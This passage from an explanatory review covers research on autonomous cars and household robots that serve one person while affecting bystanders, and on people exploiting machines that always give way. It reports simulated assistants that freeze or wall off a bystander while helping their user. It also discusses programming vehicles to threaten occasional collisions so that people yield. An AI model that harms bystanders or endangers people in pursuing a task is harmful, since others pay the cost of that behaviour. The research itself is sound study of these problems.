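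The two policies look similar when they drive among copies of themselves, but very different among recorded human drivers. The human data also reduced the average error, measured as distance from the paths people had taken, by about 60%, from 1.32 to 0.54. Recorded drivers can't brake to avoid a collision, so the test exaggerates how often real encounters would end in a crash. That also makes it useful for exposing a policy that relies on others to get out of its way.

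Simulators are now much faster, and Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried the idea again with about 63 years of simulated driving. Their reward is simpler than Apple's, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They compared the resulting policy with a leading imitation method trained on 52 days of recordings. The first column of figures includes only collisions that the policy's car caused.

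| Method | At-fault collisions among recorded drivers | Collisions among copies | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.725 |
| Imitation of 52 days of human data | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.755 |

The most realistic method isn't the safest, probably because a policy that imitates people has little practice recovering from situations they rarely get into. One drawback of adding human data to self-play was that the car left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

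The data also seems to make the policy more considerate. Cornelisse and colleagues judged from videos that it left larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for self-play alone. They attribute the faster finishes under self-play alone to the discount factor γ, which makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, whereas people mostly want to arrive on time. When the policy caused a crash, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of cases instead of 23.3%.

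The reward is still entirely selfish, so this considerate behaviour comes from the recordings, and the policy can learn people's worse habits from them too. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that the penalty ties behaviour to the recordings when self-play could explore beyond them. In practice, the policy follows the recordings fairly loosely. In the 2024 experiments, imperfect data meant that replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, but the policy learned to ignore most of those errors.

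It is less clear whose driving to use. *SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small imitator with a large model of human driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on that city's map, which shows where the lanes meet but not whether local drivers speed up or slow down as they approach those points.

### Rewards that include human drivers

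A more direct way to get considerate driving is to reward it. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, trained automated cars with the reward

R = λ_E × own driving + λ_C × other automated cars' driving + λ_S × human drivers' outcomes

The part of the reward for a car's own driving covers distance, speed and smoothness. The last term in the reward gives nearby human drivers more weight than distant ones and adds 1 when a human driver completes the merge. The cars share their observations by radio, but not their upcoming actions.

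In the test, a vehicle tries to join a motorway where automated and human-driven cars are travelling close together. The team arranged the traffic so that no single car can make enough room. One automated car has to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it, while others speed up to open the gap.

| What the automated cars count | When an automated car merges | When a human driver merges |
|---|---|---|
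| Only their own driving | Fails in more than half of attempts | Fails in most attempts |
| Also other automated cars | Succeeds in almost all | Fails in most attempts |
| Also human drivers | Succeeds in almost all, slightly more safely | Succeeds in most attempts |

The most informative result is in the middle row, where cars that had learned to help each other didn't help people. Cooperation within a fleet therefore isn't evidence that its cars will consider anyone outside it.

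The best of four networks crashed in 2.4% to 4.8% of test episodes, depending on how much the starting positions varied, and failed to complete the merge in 0.2% to 1.0%. When the starting positions varied most, the other three crashed in 13% to 79% of episodes. A considerate reward is therefore not enough if the network can't learn to drive well.

Toghi and colleagues found that traffic as a whole did best when the cars were somewhere between selfish and fully altruistic. Strongly sympathetic cars slowed down and blocked the traffic behind them until the merge was complete. Weakly sympathetic ones braked briefly, then sped up and passed, and the merging driver still got in. The group's follow-up, *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), treats finding the best level of altruism as an optimisation problem over the SVO angle.

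The simulated humans followed standard formulas for keeping distance and changing lanes. They were modeled as purely self-interested, and the simulation didn't include drivers getting annoyed behind a blocking car and overtaking dangerously. The bonus for a completed merge also rewards the cars for what the test measures. The experiment shows that cars can learn to work together to benefit a human driver, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so in situations the designers hadn't thought to reward.

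### Whether self-interest is enough

Apple's agents merged reliably with selfish rewards, while Toghi's selfish cars mostly kept the merging driver out. The two experiments differ in so many ways, including the amount of training, that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward. But a difference in what a selfish car in the main lane gains by making room could explain the results.

A self-interested car will brake for a merging car that has already pushed in, because braking prevents a crash. If the merging car is still waiting, the other car gains nothing by making room, so it has no reason even to ease off unless it gives some weight to the merging car's interests. Selfish traffic can therefore flow well among drivers who push in, as all of Apple's agents could learn to do. The rule-based human driver in Toghi's test couldn't learn to push in, and an automated car in the same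 position found more ways to merge.

The threat of retaliation could also restrain a selfish car. If drivers refused to brake for 5% of cut-ins, the car would no longer gain by cutting in. But a driver who retaliated would lose an average of 10.7 per cut-in instead of 6, and most of the benefit would go to other drivers, so each driver has a reason to leave retaliation to someone else. Apple's policy also has no memory of earlier encounters, so its copies couldn't learn to punish a particular car for what it did a minute ago.

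Avoiding crashes is a poor basis for courteous driving, because a selfish car waits when it can't rely on the other driver to brake. Careless drivers therefore get more room than careful ones, and if drivers became more attentive, the car would cut in on them more often.

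## Several people with different interests

A car that puts its passenger first can still be inconsiderate to other drivers. Most of the car's cost in the merge is its passenger's delay and discomfort, so even a car with a perfect model of what its passenger wants would cut in, lowering the passenger's cost by 4 and raising the other driver's by 6. A household robot can do similar harm when it clears the table for its user and takes away something another resident needs. In both cases the machine's objective leaves out bystanders, the other people in the same space.

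### Serving one person

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formal model of a machine that serves someone else's objective without knowing at first what it is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same surroundings, and at each step both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates it by watching the person. Because they share a reward, the robot benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it.

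Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there, but in an assistance game this isn't always best for them. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

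Recent work extends the theory for one person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change over time, but only in a sequence fixed before the game starts. It also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences change in response to the interaction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) computes exact solutions for tasks where one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty.

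### Serving several people

An assistance game with one person is fully cooperative. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) examines the case where a robot acts for several people who want different things. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, because no person's objective is quite the same as the robot's.

The designers first have to decide how to combine people's interests. They could have the robot maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, or the reward of whoever is worst off. In the merge, both rules favour waiting. Waiting lowers the total reward by 5, while cutting in lowers it by 7. The worst-off person loses 5 if the car waits and 6 if it cuts in. But if waiting lowered the passenger's reward by 6.5, the rules would disagree. Waiting would still have the smaller total loss, but the worst-off person would lose less if the car cut in, 6 instead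 of 6.5.

People then have a reason to misstate what they want. Suppose three people share a room, and a robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures they request, which must be between 15 and 25 degrees. They want 19, 21 and 22 degrees, so honest requests would set the room to 20.7. But the first person gains by asking for less and the other two by asking for more, and the requests settle at 15, 23 and 25. The room is set to 21, close to the honest result, but the robot's information about what each person wants is very distorted. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a system averages reports and nobody randomises, all but at most one person exaggerate as far as they can in every equilibrium.

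Taking the middle request would solve the problem here, because nobody could bring the temperature closer to their own preference by lying. This works when each person has one favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. Fickinger and colleagues point out that preferences about real tasks are often more complicated. Someone might be happy for a robot to vacuum before breakfast or after dinner, but not at noon.

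A robot that learns by watching people has the same weakness. One common method looks for an objective under which the robot's behaviour would match the average of everyone's demonstrations. If N people give demonstrations, someone who wants the average to be T should aim for

N × T − the sum of the other people's demonstrations

For the temperatures, this gives the second person's request as 3 × 21 − (15 + 25) = 23. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration, so the calculation isn't hard enough to protect the robot from being misled.

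The incentive to mislead depends on what the others want. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people who each demonstrated a route across a grid. The second person did best by being honest when their preferences overlapped, and by taking a misleading route when they didn't.

Changing the rule for combining demonstrations can't remove the problem entirely. Gibbard's theorem, from voting theory, applies to methods in which each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Unless the designers can restrict what people might want, such a method must limit the outcome to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of these two kinds.

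Fickinger and colleagues' way around this is to learn from actions that matter to the person for their own sake. Someone who teaches a robot to cook by making dinner has to eat the dinner, so exaggerating a liking for chilli has a price. The person then maximises

β × reward from the demonstration + reward from what the robot does later

If β is large enough, honesty is always the best strategy. Raising β can help even when it is still too small to guarantee this. In a vote with three people and three options, raising β from 0 to 1 reduced the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

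Driving probably gives weaker protection against people misrepresenting their preferences. If merging self-driving cars use people's driving to estimate how much they dislike braking, drivers gain by acting as if they hate it, and they lose little by holding their speed as long as the cars back off. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training AI models on feedback from groups with conflicting values, who may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

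### What others can still do afterwards

Bystanders often have no chance to report or demonstrate anything. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore have the machine estimate how well other people could do in the situation it leaves behind. While it is working, its reward at each step is

α₁ × r₁

where r₁ is the ordinary reward for its task. At the step that finishes the task, its reward is

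α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the machine finishes. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone could expect to collect from that state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that this function is the right one. The calculation requires estimates of what the next person might want to do, but not of who that person will be. The weights α₁ and α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set how much the machine's own task and other people count. As before, γ discounts later rewards.

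They tested the idea in a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer, then make a box in a factory. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. An agent can keep the key when it leaves or put it back. In one version, two agents work at the same time, and the first adds α₂ times the second's reward to its own at every step. An agent loses 1 at each step and a further 100 if it can't make its box.

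| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Puts the key back |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other use the key first |

Putting the key back adds 1 to the first agent's cost and takes 90 off the second's, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough. In the merge, the machine waited only if the weight was above 2/3, because waiting added 4 to its own cost and took only 6 off the driver's. Many harms to bystanders may be more like the key, easy to avoid once the machine gives them any weight at all. In the key example, raising the weight above 1 only moves 8 units of cost from one agent to the other. In another version, where the agents work one after the other, a very considerate first agent carries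 wood to the factory for the second, although the second could fetch it at the same or lower cost.

When an agent's actions may affect several people, its designers can combine those people's interests in different ways. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with a doll that each agent plays with and leaves for the next. Suppose the doll starts at 10 metres along a corridor, and three other agents will enter at 0, 1 and 10 metres. A considerate agent, ignoring its own effort, decides where to leave the doll.

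| Rule | Where the doll ends up | Distances for the three others | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 1 metre | 1, 0 and 9 | 10 |
| Best for whoever is worst off | 5 metres | 5, 4 and 5 | 14 |
| No credit for benefits, only blame for harm | 10 metres | 10, 9 and 0 | 19 |

The rule in the bottom row replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Like the cut-off in the courtesy term, this gives the agent no credit for making people better off. The agent leaves the doll alone because moving it would harm one person, however much it helped the other two.

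The designers can also give each person a separate weight. In one example, the shortest route to an exit runs through someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. With no weight on the owner, the agent takes the shortcut. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 to build a fence, which forces a third person to take the long way too.

The method is hard to apply outside a grid. Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how a robot would obtain realistic value functions, and they note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. The extra term is added only when the task ends, so a machine that expects a penalty may avoid finishing. They prove that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward and γ is 1. The other agents follow fixed policies, so they never adapt to the considerate agent or take advantage of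 it.

### Helping one person and blocking another

Some researchers avoid estimating goals by having the machine increase a person's empowerment, which is their ability to influence what happens to them. For a person in state s, empowerment is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's next few actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much the choice of actions reveals about the resulting state. Assistants usually use a simpler version without the maximum, in which the person acts at random.

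For example, someone who can step in any of four directions has 2 bits of empowerment over one step under this simpler version. If boxes block two of the directions, trying either leaves the person in place, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If they can't move at all, it is 0. An assistant that raises this number will clear boxes away without asking where the person is going, so nobody can influence it by exaggerating a goal.

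*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant meant to help only the user. The two people don't compete, since each has their own reward for reaching a goal and both can stand on the same goal square. In one grid, an assistant that was increasing the user's empowerment pushed a box into a hallway and shut the bystander out.

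To find out how common this was, they generated 400 random layouts on a 5 × 5 grid and trained two kinds of assistant. One maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if it left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
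|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave clearly different results only in the bottom two rows, where the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander whenever they came near the user. The empowerment assistant modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. Replacing empowerment with an inferred goal didn't protect bystanders, and was far worse for them when the assistant could freeze people.

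Some of the harm was less direct. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed them. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random sometimes moves that box by accident. The bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant, so the amount of harm depends on what the assistant is compared with, as it does with the courtesy term.

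The percentages aren't estimates for real homes. The program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user at the start, so the assistant always had boxes to move, and a 5 × 5 grid leaves few places to put them. The user and bystander were path-planning programs that never pushed a box back or signaled an objection.

The team's main remedy was to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They tried this in 110 further layouts, in 106 of which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell. Someone who has bought a robot to help them may not accept a lower reward, and Yang and colleagues say there is no obviously correct weight for each person.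 The assistant would also need to know what every bystander is able to do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

### Sharing objects at home

A person and a robot with separate jobs can get in each other's way. *Human-aware task planning* (2010) made an early proposal to plan the robot's day around the resident's. For example, a cleaning robot would stay out of the bedroom while the resident is dressing and clean the kitchen after breakfast. *COMMET* (2025) lists four kinds of conflict that can interrupt a household robot: the object it needs is missing, somebody wants to interact with the robot, somebody is in the way or using the object, or the object is in the wrong state, such as a container that is already full.

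Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Resource Conflicts in Human-Robot Cohabitation*, developed a planner for shared objects. The robot works out several plans the person might be following, gives each a probability, and calculates the chance that the person will be using an object at each time step. It then chooses its own plan to minimise

k₁ × cost of the plan + k₂ × overlap in use − k₃ × chance that objects are where it needs them

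where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are weights. The overlap is the sum of the person's chances of using the object over the steps when the robot would have it. If there is a 70% chance that someone will be using a frying pan at steps 3, 4 and 5, a robot that takes it for steps 4 to 6 has an overlap of 1.4. If it waits until step 6, the overlap is 0.

Their worked example is a search-and-rescue mission with two medical kits. A human commander is likely to need the first kit at steps 7 to 12. If the robot plans 12 steps ahead, it makes a longer trip to get the second kit, but if it plans further ahead, it waits, because the commander's plan brings the first kit close to the robot. In a third version, the robot can talk. It plans to borrow the first kit and return it, and asks the commander not to use it for a few steps.

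In 360 simulated problems, planning 16 steps ahead instead of 10 halved the cost of the robot's plans and reduced the share of runs with an actual conflict from 53.3% to 6.6%. But the estimated chance that an object would be available when the robot needed it fell from 100% to 25%. The lower-cost plans relied on the person to leave things in convenient places. The simulated commander never changed plans in response to the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that real people may adapt or refuse to negotiate, and suggest that the robot should then fetch the other kit instead.

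### Help that nobody asked for

A robot that tidies or fetches things unasked has to predict what people will want later, and its mistakes make work for them. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested such robots in three simulated households over several weeks. The robots learned the residents' routines and moved objects to where they predicted someone would need them. If a robot put a cereal bowl on the counter when the user had planned to eat at the table, the user could eat at the counter, put the bowl back, or take it to the table.

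Researchers had usually tested these robots against recordings, in which the person's actions don't change in response to the robot. Patel and Chernova instead used two simulated users. One followed a scripted routine and collected objects from wherever the robot had left them. The other used a large language model to decide whether to accept, undo or redirect each of the robot's moves. The table gives the results as percentages of the moves the user would have made without a robot. Moves saved are those the user could skip, minus any extra moves needed to undo the robot's work. Disrupted moves are those where the user had to get an object from the wrong place.

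| Robot | Moves saved, scripted user | Disrupted, scripted user | Moves saved, adapting user | Disrupted, adapting user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO (earlier method) | 16.6% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK (earlier method) | 20.3% | 48.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | 19.5% | 25.2% | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP (their method) | 30.8% | 10.1% | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of the next moves | 51.3% | 8.8% | 44.4% | 8.2% |

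With the adapting user, STREAK created about 1.6 extra moves for every move the user would have made without it. On recordings, it was the better of the two earlier methods, with an accuracy score of 0.68 out of 1, but its score was almost 0 with the adapting user. When the robot misplaces something and the user responds, the house ends up in a state the robot hasn't learned about, so the robot makes more mistakes. It then learns from records that include those mistakes.

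In a test with the scripted user, removing the rejected moves from the records reduced the moves saved by 14.3 percentage points and increased disruption by 19.1. Patel and Chernova think this is because the remaining records no longer resemble a home with a robot in it. GAP infers which larger goal the user is pursuing, such as making breakfast, and tracks how often the user accepts each placement. After a rejection, it waits a while before trying the same placement again.

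No real people took part, and the measure treats every move as equally tiring. It also covers only one user per household, so it wouldn't count a second resident's search for the cereal bowl. If two residents wanted the bowl in different places, a robot that learned from their corrections would favour whoever moved the bowl back more often, which would give both a reason to correct the robot more often.

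## How people treat machines that give way

People can also take advantage of a considerate machine without misreporting what they want. In the merge, a driver who knows that the self-driving car will always wait can hold speed at a cost of 0. With one driver, this outcome has the lowest total cost in the table, 5. But if ten drivers in a row do it and each adds 5 for the car's delay, the delay adds up to a cost of 50, even though any one of them could have let the car in for a total cost of 7. The car gets stuck because people have learned that they don't have to make room for it, unlike Trautman's robot, which froze because it expected people not to make room.

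### Chicken at the crossing

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the game of chicken to a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. Today most pedestrians let the car go first even when they have the right of way, because they would be hurt much more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver and follows the law, so a pedestrian who steps out can count on it to stop.

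The argument applies only when the car has enough distance to brake, so it doesn't cover someone who steps out right in front of a fast car. Pedestrians also have to know that the car is automated. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball accepts that people may stay cautious while they can't tell which cars have human drivers. The argument also depends on people taking whatever they can safely get, which they don't always do with one another.

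Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. He sees this as partly a benefit, since it could give streets back to pedestrians.

### How small a threat is enough

If the driver in the merge has to choose without seeing the machine's move, the driver's average loss is, as in the random equilibrium, 100q from holding speed and 3 + 3q from braking, where q is the chance that the machine cuts in. The driver therefore brakes once q passes about 3%, so a machine that cut in once in 25 merges could make every driver brake.

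The threat alone doesn't help the machine, though. If every driver brakes and the machine cuts in 4% of the time and waits otherwise, it loses 5.8 on average, more than the 5 it loses by always waiting. It gains only if it can see the driver braking and then go, in which case it loses 1. But then a driver who brakes always loses 6, so the machine has to cut in on more than 6% of the drivers who hold speed.

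Sequential Chicken, a model by Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, gives both sides several chances to react. A vehicle and a pedestrian (or a second vehicle) approach the same point along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. Each turn costs them time, and a crash costs them much more. If the vehicle is y squares away and the pedestrian is x squares away, their choices lead to one of four new positions:

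| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | (y − 1, x − 1) | (y − 1, x − 2) |
| Vehicle fast | (y − 2, x − 1) | (y − 2, x − 2) |

The value of the current position is the value of this small game at its Nash equilibrium. The computer starts with positions near the crossing point and works outwards.

When the two are equally far away, each slows down with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. If one slows and the other doesn't, that breaks the tie, and both go fast from then on. But there is always some chance that neither slows in time. Fox and colleagues conclude that optimal play must include a risk of collision when position is the only signal of what each side intends.

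The model leaves out steering, stopping completely and any signal other than speed. It assumes that each side knows how bad each outcome is for the other, and the basic version makes the outcomes equally bad for both. It shows what would happen if both sides already understood the game, but it has no memory of earlier encounters, so it can't represent how people learn that a machine always gives way.

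### The danger behind the threat

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, argue that a small risk of collision would solve the freezing problem, because some pedestrians would then give way. But they call it unethical to program a vehicle to hit people occasionally. If someone died, a court might treat the programming as premeditation.

In the merge, even a small threat can be dangerous. Suppose the machine pushes in on 7% of the drivers who hold speed, and 2% of drivers aren't looking. About one merge in 700 then ends in a collision, even if every attentive driver brakes. If the driver counts a collision as a loss of 100,000 instead of 100, a threat of just over 0.006% is enough, and the collision rate falls to about one in 830,000. But a driver who always held speed would see the machine push in only once in about 17,000 merges,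 so they would conclude from experience that it always waits. Careless human drivers create a similar threat unintentionally, and people learn about it from the crashes.

Camara and Fox's alternative is to use milder penalties, such as sounding a horn or coming uncomfortably close to a pedestrian who won't yield. (Other proposals include jets of water.) Milder penalties have to be used much more often. If the penalty to a driver from the machine pushing in is only 10, the machine has to push in on more than 60% of drivers who hold speed. If the penalty is less than 6, no frequency is enough, because the driver would rather accept it than brake. Camara and Fox add that it is unclear whether deliberately imposing even small harms on the public is legal.

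Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of the model with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps so that they also moved slowly. A person on board could cut the power at any moment.

Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but the experimenter influenced this rate by moving the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. People became more likely to yield as they got nearer, much as the model predicts. But the best fit implied that they valued avoiding a crash at only 3 seconds of their time. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an uncomfortable near miss, or trusted the operator to stop. The operator made three emergency stops, and all three pedestrians said they had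 been testing the operator and wouldn't have been so aggressive otherwise.

An earlier experiment that Camara and Fox describe, with pairs of people walking towards each other, also gave a value of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, people acted as if almost no time saving was worth a collision. So people respond to danger, but these experiments don't show that a threatening vehicle gets through crowds better than one that always yields. Soni and Fox didn't test an always-yielding vehicle.

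### Taking more from machines than from people

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people are less considerate towards AI than towards one another. They recruited Americans online to play games for small amounts of money, each playing once against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game, so it didn't always give way.

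In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In Chicken, the game most like the merge, each player gets 70 if both hold back and nothing if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20.

| Game | Decisions | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
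|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 201 | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 150 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 100 | 43% | 22% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, so distrust doesn't explain these differences. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain them either. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperating partner earns more than the partner but less than they would by cooperating, and the difference in that game was too small to be statistically significant. In the reciprocity game, players could keep $2 or split it equally with a partner who had just taken a risk for them. Those who kept it felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

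The evidence is strongest for second players in the trust game, who already know that their partner has cooperated. They are in much the same position as a driver who knows that a self-driving car will wait. The results for chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are weaker, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests and both results would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold with two-sided tests.

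The team repeated the trust game with 422 more people and the game of chicken with 214, and described the AI differently. People still exploited it in the trust game, even when its earnings went to an institution. In chicken, more people cooperated than before, which the team attributes partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of these games had an identifiable person who lost out when the AI did. Drivers might treat a self-driving car better because it often has a passenger.

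The effect also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American sample in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In Japan, 66% of second players in the trust game cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41% and 42%. Japanese players who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 on a guilt scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

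Karpus and colleagues found less exploitation of machines in Japan than in the United States. They describe it as absent in Japan, but their study could have missed a modest effect there. Even so, a car company can't assume that drivers in Tokyo will treat its cars as drivers in San Francisco do.

### Drivers and pedestrians on the road

Human drivers cut in closer in front of Waymo's self-driving cars than in front of human-driven cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's public recordings to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in front of other human-driven cars nearby.

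| Measure | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median slowing by the car behind over two seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

The difference in the median gap remained when the team compared only cases with similar speeds. The team suggests that drivers may deliberately exploit a car that won't contest the gap, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably and needs less room. The recordings can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show what drivers believed or whether they noticed the car was a Waymo.

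The figures also look less alarming in context. The smallest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo. Most drivers who cut in ahead of it appear to have been going faster, so the gap was already widening. The Waymo usually had to slow down only slightly and could still make progress.

Across 3,438 decisions in a simulator, people overtook about as often when the oncoming car was automated as when they believed a person was driving it. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, had 30 people decide whether to overtake a slow car while another car approached in the opposite lane. In one session, the approaching car had no driver and carried a visible sensor. In the other, participants believed that the experimenter was driving it from a second simulator, but the same program controlled it in both sessions. People may take few liberties in this situation because a head-on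 collision is frightening whoever is driving.

Mohammad and colleagues point out that earlier studies of other manoeuvres had mixed results. In two of them, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of automated vehicles, but the researchers had told them beforehand how such vehicles behave. Studies that gave no such information found no difference. This pattern fits Millard-Ball's argument, which depends on people knowing that the car will yield. An early finding of no difference may therefore not last once people have shared the road with these cars for a few years.

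*Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* reports that aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of automated vehicles than of human-driven ones, while moderate and defensive drivers were not. A merging car needs only one driver to make room. If 20% of drivers refuse and the rest let it in, an average of only 0.25 drivers will pass before it can merge. A car on a street full of pedestrians is more vulnerable, because each person who steps out can stop it again.

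Pedestrians have often been cautious around automated vehicles so far. In a survey, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) found that they were mostly more cautious when facing automated vehicles than human-driven ones. In a trial in Greenwich, pedestrians sharing a path with small automated vehicles tended to keep or move to one side when one passed. The trial report, published by the British transport research company TRL, warns that behaviour may change as people get used to the vehicles.

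### Whether to mark automated cars

If people exploit only the cars they know are automated, leaving those cars unmarked might protect them. Suppose half of merging cars are automated and always wait, while human drivers push in 8% of the time. A driver who can't tell them apart faces an average risk of 4%, which is above the 3% threshold, so they brake for every merging car. If the automated cars are marked, the driver brakes only for those driven by humans.

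This protection disappears as automated cars become common. Once they make up more than about 61% of merging traffic, the average risk falls below the threshold, and the driver holds speed for every merging car. The remaining human drivers still push in 8% of the time, so leaving the automated cars unmarked now makes collisions with those human drivers more likely.

It may also be impossible to hide that a car has no driver. In *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, De Winter and colleagues (2024) found that cyclists could tell with 93% accuracy whether a car had a driver. The cyclists also wanted to be told when a car was driving itself, understandably, because they can't look for eye contact or a wave when there is no driver.

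Karpus and colleagues discuss a similar idea for online AI agents, which could pass as human to get more cooperation. They warn that people who can't be sure whether they are dealing with a person might start to exploit other people too.

### Firmness, signals, penalties and favours

The simplest remedy is for the machine to give way less often, and some companies have made their cars more assertive. But this conflicts with the safety methods described earlier, because a driver who knows that the machine will always drop back, or that a safety filter will stop it, has no reason to brake. Such a machine can be firm only with people who don't know its rules or who can adjust so easily that they don't mind.

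Visible signals of intent help when both sides are willing to adjust but don't know who will go first, as with the yielding car in New York that made drivers hesitate because it crept forward. Fox and colleagues suggest signalling to reduce the risk of collision in their model. Signals do little against someone who wants to exploit the machine. That person can step out more safely when a light shows that the car is stopping, and can easily ignore a light that shows it is going if the car will stop anyway.

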